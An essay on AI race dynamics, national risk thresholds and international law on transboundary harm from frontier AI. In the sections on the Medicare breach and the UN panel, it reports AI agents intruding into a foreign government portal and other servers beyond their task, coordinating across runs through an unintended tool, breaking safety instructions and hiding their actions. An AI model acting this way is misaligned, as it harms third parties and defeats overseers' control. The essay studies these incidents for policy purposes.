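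More rivals can make matters worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they should expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off.

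### Does a bigger catastrophe stop the race?

Two recent models give opposite answers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates Tan's payoffs compactly. With V for the value of AGI, π for the chance that it is safe, D for the cost of a catastrophe, I for the cost of building the system, and S for the share of the value that the second player gets,

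leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first whenever the leader's payoff is higher. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the leader's payoff is higher when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose building the system costs 1, the follower gets a tenth of the value, and AGI is 90% likely to be safe. Each player wants to go first once AGI is worth more than about 1.4. But if a catastrophe would do 100 in damage, the leader should expect a net loss unless AGI is worth at least 13.6. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", because players race there even though the winner should expect a net loss. Raising the damage to 1,000 moves the top of the range to about 125 without making anyone more cautious. On this view, a smaller AI disaster that served as a warning wouldn't stop the race either.

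*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches the more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If they think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the value of winning, both race, especially when they are almost level. If they think it would do enough harm, both pause out of self-interest. In between, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leading state may pause while the other takes the chance to race. Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

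A simple game shows where the disagreement lies. Each country's payoff is 1 for winning, 0 for losing safely and −C for a catastrophe. If both countries pause, each has a 50% chance of winning later, with no risk of catastrophe. If only one races, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, and otherwise the racing country wins.

| A country's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races, and a second racer adds no risk | Rival races, and a second racer adds another 15 points |
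|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.35 − 0.30C |
| Pausing is better when | C is above 2.33 | never | C is above 2.33 |

The middle column shows Tan's result. If the rival is racing anyway and a second racer adds no risk, the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the country does, so it may as well try to win. In the last column, the country's own racing adds to the danger, so it pauses if the potential catastrophe is large enough, even if the rival doesn't. Which column applies depends largely on the kind of harm. Every extra racer adds to the chance of a stolen model or an escaped agent. But if the danger is that whoever first builds a superintelligence will lose control of it, one country's restraint may achieve little while its rival continues.

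Timing also matters. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will keep going. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of being first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the prize may be smaller than racers believe and that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country that treats its rival's speed as fixed could be creating the competition it fears.

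None of these models includes one country that sees the danger clearly and another that doesn't. Roussel and colleagues come closest, because they stress that states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. They cite open letters, expert statements and polls to argue that perceived danger is rising. But this evidence comes mostly from researchers and the public, while governments make the decision, and a president who calls the warnings a "hoax" may not be moved by a poll. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. The paper's argument is still useful to anyone who wants stricter thresholds abroad, because credible evidence of the danger could change a foreign government's choice without a treaty.

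### When rivals slow down without being told to

The most detailed answer so far is in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (24 September 2026), which the economists Fudenberg and Koh wrote in response to Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

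Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate g, a fraction of full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's AI improves.

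Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which a firm that is ahead may wait for safety and its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety. In the simplest version, the yearly rate of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The result then depends on where that rate lies:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
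- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable, so what each firm expects of the other decides the outcome.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

Pacing gives up a fraction 1 − g of full speed. If both firms slow down together, each loses α in profit growth per unit of speed but avoids β in damage from its rival, for a net loss of α − β. If a firm slows down while its rival always races, it still suffers that damage, so it loses the full α. The danger must therefore be much greater before a firm will slow down alone.

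If α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 and safety improves at half of full speed, the two cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, or yearly chances of disaster of about 10% and 18%. If safety improved at 90% of full speed, those chances would fall to about 2% and 4%, because keeping pace with safety would sacrifice little growth. Patience is another reason to keep pace when the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety.

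These inputs are invented, but they show how much more risk self-interested firms can accept than a public threshold would allow. With the slower safety research, firms facing a 5% yearly chance of disaster would race, although that is 5,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 used earlier. They would race because they lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted some of the losses to society. A government should count those losses, but it may count only the ones at home, as the five-country model shows.

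If safety is already far behind at the start, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. In the example above, with a disaster rate of 0.15 a year and firms that discount future profits at 25% a year, pacing can be sustained as long as firms can't hide their progress for more than about four years. At a disaster rate of 0.11, the limit is about eight months, so rivals need to detect each other's progress sooner when the danger is lower. If the danger is high enough for pacing to make sense whatever the rival does, how long detection takes no longer matters. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay, though countries would also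 need a form of verification that they both trust.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop, and disaster becomes certain in the long run. Distrust can have the same effect, even if both firms would gladly stop together, when each thinks the other may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or never stop, and with a lot of trust, racing forever becomes very unlikely. Two sensible governments that judge the danger correctly could therefore still destroy themselves because each is wrong about the other.

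More openness doesn't always help. A firm that will learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait and stop second, so a modest improvement in monitoring can break an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. Roussel and colleagues also cite a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes racers skimp on safety. These results are compatible if the effect depends on what a firm learns, since it has reason to hurry if a rival is close behind but reason to stop if it gets reliable news that the rival has stopped.

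### The case for national differences

Countries have different needs, so a single worldwide threshold may not be the best remedy for lax national ones. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion, and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. A country with few doctors may lose much more than a rich one if strict rules delay a medical model.

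The five-country model can include a country with special needs. Suppose strictness costs one country four times as much as the others, 20s<sup>2</sup> instead of 5s<sup>2</sup>, while its AI still causes total harm of 10(1 − s). Counting every country's losses, the best strictness for this country is 0.25, where its rules cost 1.25 and its AI causes harm of 7.5, a total loss of 8.75. Uniform rules would make it fully strict, which would cost 20 to prevent harm of 10 and raise the total loss by 11.25. But if left alone, the country would choose only 0.05, since it ignores the harm abroad. Its special needs justify a laxer threshold than its neighbours have, though still one five times as strict as it would choose for itself.

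Regulators can also learn from one another if their countries test models in different ways, because they can compare which method finds the most dangers. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Variety makes it easier to act early, because one country's mistake need not spread to the others. This is a better argument for varying methods than for varying levels of risk, however. A country that tries a new kind of audit mostly takes the risk itself, but one that allows a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 imposes that risk on everyone else too.

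A common rule can be worse than none if it is too lax or too strict. If the five countries agreed on a strictness of 0.1 and did no more than that, each would bear 9.05, compared with 8.2 if they acted alone. If the true harm from each country's AI were 2 instead of 10, full strictness would leave each country bearing 5, compared with about 1.9 if they acted alone. A treaty is usually harder to amend than a national law, so either mistake could last for years.

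*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies that invest in both performance and safety at different stages of development. In the model, a weak minimum standard can leave the product less safe than no standard, perhaps because one company relies on the rule and does less checking itself. But some standards leave both companies better off, because each can be sure that the other will keep its commitments. Regulating only one of them doesn't achieve the full gain.

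Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) return to the race between safe and unsafe developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Punishing all unsafe behaviour can lower the developers' welfare when the risk is small, and a regulator may not know how large the risk is. In their alternative, developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those who break the promise are punished. This avoids most of the damage from unnecessary rules and, where safety is in everyone's interest, improves safety more than punishment alone. For countries, the equivalent would be a club that penalises members that cheat. But it would not penalise countries that never join, and the country with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would have the least reason to join.

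The case for national differences is therefore strongest where the harm stays within one country. Countries can reasonably disagree about how accurate a medical chatbot must be, how to test it and which harms to deal with first. They can also divide a shared limit on cross-border risk unequally, giving a larger allowance to a country that would lose more from strict rules. But if each country sets its own allowance, people everywhere face at least the risk that the laxest country chooses.

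## Legal duties to prevent and repair harm abroad

International law already requires a state to take care that activities on its territory don't cause significant harm elsewhere. This no-harm rule grew out of disputes over smoke, sea mines and rivers, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers AI.

### From a smelter to a general rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged farms and forests across the American border. The two governments took the dispute, known as the Trail Smelter case, to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that a state may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set an international safety threshold for the smelter by capping the sulphur dioxide it could emit each hour, with different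 caps for different seasons and weather.

In 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the Court inferred that it must have known about them and ruled that it should have warned the ships.

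Most of the detail comes from the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles cover risks ranging from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disaster, which is how many people would describe frontier AI. They require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent such harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

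The duty to prevent harm abroad is one of due diligence, which means a state must take the care that other states can reasonably expect. A state that took this care hasn't breached the duty even if harm occurs. The required care increases with the danger, and a rich state with capable institutions has to do more than a poor one.

A state can't excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law. Britain tried a similar defense after the American Civil War, in which a British-built warship, the *Alabama*, had attacked Union shipping. The tribunal rejected it, finding that Britain had neglected its duty to amend inadequate laws. The United States won that case, so it would be awkward for American lawyers to use the lack of an AI law from Congress as a defense now.

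States have never turned the 2001 articles into a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on them in its final years, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only took note of them. But the ICJ has since confirmed that some of the same duties bind every state as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as law.

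In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess an industrial project that may significantly harm a neighbour. It found that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a shared river without first informing the commission it runs with Argentina. But Argentina hadn't proved that the working mill polluted the river, so the mill stayed open and Uruguay paid nothing. In 2015 the Court ruled against Costa Rica for building a road beside a Nicaraguan river without assessing the risk, but again found no proof of significant harm. A country that complains about AI can likewise expect a ruling without compensation unless it can prove damage. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court added that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

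### From assessment to information

Suppose a company in country A plans to train a model that might help criminals shut down hospitals in country C. If the 2001 articles apply, country A first has to assess the harm the model could do abroad. The company may carry out the assessment, but its own safety report would not be enough, because an authority designated by country A has to evaluate the assessment and country A is responsible for the conclusions.

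Next, A must require the company to get permission before it starts and again before any major change. If the company breaks the terms, A must act, withdrawing permission if necessary. The United States does not require such permission for frontier models.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, A must notify C and send C the assessment and the technical information behind it. A must then delay its decision for up to six months while C responds.

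Either country can ask for consultations to find safeguards that both can accept. The two countries weigh the benefits to A against the possible harm to C, and consider the cost of prevention, how much of it C would pay, and the standards C applies to similar activities at home. C can hardly insist on tests that it doesn't require of its own developers, so a government has a practical reason to set its own threshold before it complains about another country's.

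C has no veto. If the talks fail, A may go ahead, though it must still take C's interests into account. If A never notifies C, C can demand an explanation, and A may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period while they talk. But C must first document its reasons for suspecting a risk, which would be very hard if the risk came from an internal model C had never heard of.

Once the activity has begun, A and C must keep exchanging information that could help to prevent harm. Under Article 13, states should also inform the people at risk and seek their views. But Article 14 lets a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. For a frontier model, those exceptions could cover most of what C wants to know.

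### Letting the neighbours comment

The Espoo Convention of 1991 shows how a government can seek the views of people abroad. It applies mainly in Europe, and the United States signed but never ratified it. A country that plans a listed project, such as an oil refinery or a nuclear reactor, must notify any other member country likely to suffer significant harm. It must then prepare a document describing the project, the alternatives (including not going ahead), the likely effects and ways to reduce them. The document must also state the assumptions behind the predictions and the gaps in knowledge, and include a summary for non-specialists.

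People in the affected country must have an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of people in the country planning the project. The planning country's government has to take the comments into account, but it doesn't have to follow them. It must send the affected country its final decision with reasons.

A low probability of disaster doesn't necessarily remove the duty to notify neighbouring countries. Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in 2013 without notifying its neighbours, because it thought a serious accident too unlikely. After complaints from abroad, including one from a German member of parliament, the Espoo Convention's compliance committee found in 2016 that Britain should have notified them. An AI company that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million could expect the same finding under a similar treaty.

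The Espoo document would suit a frontier model fairly well. The alternatives it describes might include a model without the dangerous ability, or one available only to approved users. Deciding whom to notify would be harder than for a reactor, which mostly endangers its region. A model could harm people in nearly 200 countries, and few of those governments have staff who could assess it. The Commission suggests that states exchange information through an international organisation when a risk affects many of them. Such an organisation could also translate the documents and collect the comments.

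A six-month wait for each version would also have overlapped with the next one at OpenAI, which went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. It would be better to do one assessment for a whole range of capability, and a new one before the developer trains a model likely to exceed that range. The new assessment would have to come before training because agents have already caused harm abroad while being trained.

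A treaty that copied only Espoo's promise of equal treatment would achieve little, because if people in A had no right to comment on a model, people in C would have none either. Citizens' panels in several affected countries would work better than open comments for finding out how much risk people abroad accept.

### An agent in a foreign government's server

A state is responsible for a private company's conduct mainly when it directs or controls that conduct. There is no sign that the US government directed the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, so the intrusion was not an act of the American state. Australia would have to argue that the US government itself failed to supervise OpenAI.

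The argument also depends on where the agent ran. The 2001 articles place the main duty on the state in whose territory the activity takes place. If OpenAI had run the agent in a data centre in a third country, Australia might have had to complain to that country instead, even if nobody there understood what the computers were doing.

Developing countries objected to a similar burden while the articles were being negotiated. According to Pemmaraju, an earlier draft held a state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk. A later draft presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, which did not satisfy countries that relied on foreign companies' technology. The American company Union Carbide, for example, controlled the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. Any country that hosts foreign-owned data centres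 now has reason to share these countries' concern.

The American government almost certainly didn't know about the intrusion when it happened, since OpenAI seems to have missed it for weeks. Not knowing isn't a complete defence, because the duty concerns the risk of such an intrusion. The International Law Commission asks what a properly informed observer would have known, and expects states to actively look for dangerous activities.

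Whether such an observer would have foreseen this intrusion is debatable. The United States was among the countries that warned at Seoul in 2024 about models evading human oversight, so it knew of the general danger. But this agent was only meant to research medical spending, and the Hugging Face intrusion came a month later. That intrusion made such behaviour much harder to call unforeseeable, so the victim of another intrusion like this one would have a stronger case.

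Australia's case is weakest on harm. To be "significant", harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and it must have a real, objectively measurable detrimental effect. Information Age quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as calling the direct implications of the incident "minor", which the United States would certainly cite in its defense. Australia could reply that the whole activity was dangerous, since an agent that gets into a statistics portal might next get into a hospital's systems. That is a good argument for demanding better precautions, but not for compensation.

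Australia has a better case on due diligence. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such breaches. A government that lets companies decide this can't easily claim to be monitoring them. The United States could reply that the standard of care is what people generally considered appropriate at the time, and that few countries had rules for AI agents in June 2026. But California and the EU already required developers to report some serious incidents.

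### Does a rule about smoke cover software?

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wrote that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from it, as fumes flow from a smelter. On a narrow reading, this rules out most AI incidents, such as an agent copying a file, because they have no comparable physical effect.

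On a broader reading, an AI agent that shuts down a ventilator causes physical harm, even if it acts through a cable. The Commission's reason for the limit gives this reading some support, because the Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy and didn't mention software. The broader reading fits deaths and damaged equipment best, and would probably not cover stolen data or a false news story, however much damage they did.

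The Commission also used a weapons stockpile to distinguish accidents from misuse. Having the stockpile doesn't imply that anybody will use the weapons in a war, but explosives can go off by accident, and that risk comes from the stockpile itself. An AI agent that escapes during a test resembles the accidental explosion, while a criminal who uses a released model to attack a hospital resembles the war. The articles would then cover the escape more easily than the attack, even though misuse may be the greater danger.

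Lawyers who work on cyberattacks usually start from the Corfu Channel case, whose rule doesn't depend on pollution. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, concluded that a state must act when it knows that someone is using its territory for a cyber operation that seriously affects another state. But most of the group rejected a general duty to monitor networks or prevent attacks in advance. By this standard, the United States had no duty to Australia in June, because the agent had finished before anyone knew about it.

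Governments also disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a binding obligation. France, Finland and the Netherlands have described it as an obligation, while Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that it is binding yet. A victim's government therefore needs the broader environmental rule, which requires prevention, even though the cyber rule more clearly covers computers.

AI agents add another dispute. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that attribution and due diligence depend on identifiable human intent, which an autonomous agent may lack. Participants at a workshop described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* disagreed about whether AI in cyber operations raises any new legal problems. The worry about intent seems overstated for due diligence, though intent is a much bigger obstacle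 in criminal law. A careless government can breach its duty of due diligence without anyone intending harm, and the International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) points out that international law increasingly relies on effects, causation and foreseeability.

### Who pays when prevention fails

Under the no-harm rule, a careful state may owe nothing to people who suffer damage, so other rules have to determine who compensates them. An ordinary negligence claim requires proof that somebody was careless, which a hospital in C would struggle to provide if it can't inspect the model. Strict liability removes that requirement, so whoever is liable pays even if they took every precaution. Channelling goes further and directs all claims to one party, so victims don't have to work out which of several companies was at fault.

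The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on sharing such losses favour prompt compensation without proof of fault. But they have the same scope as the articles on prevention, so they have the same problem with digital harm. Three older treaty systems offer more detailed models.

| System | Who pays first | Who pays after that |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (Paris Convention and its supplement) | The reactor's operator, insured for at least €700 million | The operator's country (€500 million), then the member countries together (€300 million) |
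| Space (1972 Liability Convention) | The state that launched the object, without a fixed limit | Nobody |
| Oil tankers (1992 conventions) | The ship's owner, insured up to a limit that depends on the ship's size | A fund that companies receiving oil by sea pay for |

The space convention gives governments the strongest reason to be careful, because a state is strictly liable for damage on the ground even when a private company launched the rocket. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. If a treaty made the United States liable in the same way for harm from American AI models, it would probably license the companies and make them buy insurance, as it does for rocket launches. But that liability would also make the United States very unlikely to sign the treaty.

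The oil spill compensation system makes the industry pay, but its limits on compensation can be far too low. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the owner's insurance and the fund made about €172 million available. Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.6 billion, roughly nine times as much.

Tran examines whether AI could borrow from the nuclear system and similar schemes. If an American AI agent disabled hospitals in C and caused €2 billion of damage, the victims would receive €1.5 billion, or 75% of their losses, under a treaty that copied the three nuclear layers. The developer's insurer would pay €700 million and taxpayers would pay €800 million, more than half of the compensation.

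Tran warns that public backing of this kind can leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses. The United States first introduced such backing in 1957 because companies and insurers were reluctant to enter the nuclear industry without it. AI companies need no encouragement to invest, so a fund that developers pay for would be fairer. Contributions could depend on a company's sales, or on how well its safeguards perform in independent tests, which would also reward prevention.

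It is harder to decide which company should receive the claims. The operator of a reactor is easy to identify and usually large. With AI, one company may develop a model, another modify it and a third supply it to customers, and Tran considers it close to infeasible to choose one of them as a general rule. A small company that adapted an open model could go bankrupt before its victims received much, while making the original developer pay would hold it liable for changes it never saw.

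This objection is much weaker for the agents that have already caused trouble abroad. They were still under one developer's control, so a treaty could channel claims for the harm to that developer and leave the harder cases until later. The treaty might also hold developers liable when criminals steal a model. Nuclear operators are liable even for accidents that terrorists cause, because the operators are in the best position to guard the plant.

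A pooled fund would suit harm that victims can't trace to any one model. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people injured by vaccines in many poorer countries could claim from an international scheme without proving fault. A similar fund would need a definition of an AI incident, and members would argue about who should contribute. Tran recalls that countries with careful nuclear industries, or none, objected to paying for accidents elsewhere. Minimum insurance requirements as high as those for nuclear power could also exclude poor countries, which may need the protection most.

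### What a victim abroad could claim today

No treaty gives victims of foreign AI a right to compensation like the one that victims of a tanker spill may have. A government can make a diplomatic claim against the developer's country. If that country is the United States, the government can take it to the International Court of Justice only with American consent or under a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute. The United States withdrew its acceptance of the Court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s.

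A person or business can sue the company. In Australia, for example, the law firm Thomson Geer says that an organisation may be liable in negligence for harm by its AI agent if it owed the victim a duty of care, could reasonably have foreseen the harm and could have reduced it through better design, testing or supervision. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* goes further and says that organisations will "in many cases" be liable for what their agents do. Both firms are writing mainly about organisations that use agents in Australia. A foreign developer with no connection to the victim could dispute both the duty of care and the court's power to hear the case.

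A victim who wins in a court at home may still not be paid. If the company has no assets there, the victim has to ask a court in the company's country to enforce the judgment. The victim can instead sue in the company's country from the start, but American courts can decline a case that they think belongs elsewhere. They sent the Bhopal victims' claims to India in 1986, and Union Carbide settled for $470 million three years later.

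Consumers in the EU have a better claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. But the directive protects individuals, not hospitals or governments, and it applies only to products on the EU market, so it doesn't cover an internal model that escapes during a test.

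Criminal law would punish the company but might not compensate anyone. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't have intentions. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the required intention or knowledge, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something nobody foresaw. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) also finds the law unclear about who is responsible for an agent's acts, though the victim's duty to report a breach is unchanged.

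The Australian government's review after the Medicare breach suggested an offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age, a company would commit it if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence resembles due diligence but applies to the company instead of the state, and it avoids the question of what the agent intended. The government has accepted the recommendation, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the related reporting proposals only ask officials to consider new rules. Legislation is due next year.

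If a criminal in country B used a model from country A to attack patients in country C, the patients would have one of the weakest claims. They could sue the criminal if he were found and had money. To recover damages from the developer, they would have to convince a court that the developer owed a duty to strangers in another country and that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attack. A public safety threshold in A would help with the second point, because they could show that the developer had broken it.

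## What existing international bodies and agreements do

The government of country C could have warned its hospitals if someone had told it what the model could do. Several international bodies and agreements now deal with AI. A practical way to judge them is to ask whether, if a developer crossed a dangerous capability level tomorrow, any of them would require anyone to tell another country or to stop.

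### Assessing the evidence

Governments that disagree about the facts will struggle to agree on a limit, so two groups of scientists assess the evidence for them. The older group writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes risks and possible safeguards but doesn't recommend policies. It can point out that companies rarely state numerical limits, for example, but it doesn't suggest what those limits should be.

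The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works under a similar restriction. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American opposition. The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that members serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The reports cover only non-military AI, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. That protects the panel from governments that would prefer a softer text, but it also makes the findings easier for governments to disown later than those of the UN's climate reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

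The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the central problem is that policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel has tried to shorten that delay with briefs on single topics. It published the first, on the Hugging Face intrusion, on 21 September.

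The brief concludes that three conditions for losing control of an AI system came together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* adds that the agents coordinated across separate runs through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose. The panel draws an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better cybersecurity might not contain an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring.

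The most useful finding for setting thresholds is that the problem is moving from models to agents. A capability threshold usually applies to a model, but a model is more dangerous when it has internet access and an administrator's password. A threshold for agents would therefore have to cover both the model and the system around it. The panel calls for that kind of assurance but doesn't propose a threshold level.

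Its members don't all describe the danger the same way. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, warned that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation. Because he leads both groups of scientists, a conclusion that appears in both reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if the groups had different leaders.

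### Testing models together

Government institutes that test AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is more accurate, since the network compares ways of measuring models and doesn't rule on whether they are safe.

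The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models. The first, in 2024, used a version of Meta's Llama. Later ones compared results across languages and tested agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The main purpose was to find out how much the results depend on who runs the tests.

Test results can depend heavily on test conditions. Suppose two countries agree to block any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks. One country's institute gives the model a single attempt at each task, and it succeeds 40% of the time. The other allows five attempts and counts a task as completed if any of them succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the model completes about 92% of the tasks. It is allowed in the first country and blocked in the second. A shared threshold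 is therefore of little use unless countries also agree on test conditions, and this network is the body best placed to work those out.

The network has no threshold of its own and no power over developers. A member institute gets access to a model through its own country's laws or by agreement with the company. If an institute found something alarming, the network's arrangements wouldn't oblige it to tell the other members.

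### Asking companies to report

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and that October they published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include checking models for dangers such as helping with weapons or copying themselves, publishing what a model can and can't do, and sharing information about incidents. The code is voluntary and doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

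In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first 20 organisations to take part included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Publication lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one drops a practice. But the reports describe general procedures, so a foreign government wouldn't learn from them that a model had recently crossed a dangerous level.

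The OECD has also defined an AI incident, which no summit has done. Its 2024 definition covers events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet. The Medicare breach was arguably a hazard, and a reporting rule limited to incidents might not have covered it. The OECD's own incident monitor relies on news reports, so it can't include events that journalists haven't heard of.

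### A treaty with wide exemptions

Only one of these arrangements, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, is a treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. Countries sign to show support, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members.

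Each party to the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It must also seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion "as appropriate". Most of the other arrangements give the public no role. The convention contains no numerical threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities.

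Article 25 comes close to a duty to warn. It requires the parties to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that have come up in research or in private companies. But they only have to do so "as appropriate", so each party judges what the others need to know.

The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier AI. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures".

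If the United States had ratified the convention before June 2026, the research exemption would have seemed to cover OpenAI's agent, because it was an internal model. Australia could have argued that an agent able to break into a health service's servers threatens people's privacy, which would have brought the exercise back under the convention. That seems the better reading. But Australia would also have had to be a party, and the United States could still have decided that a warning wasn't appropriate.

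### Summits, and a dialogue for 193 countries

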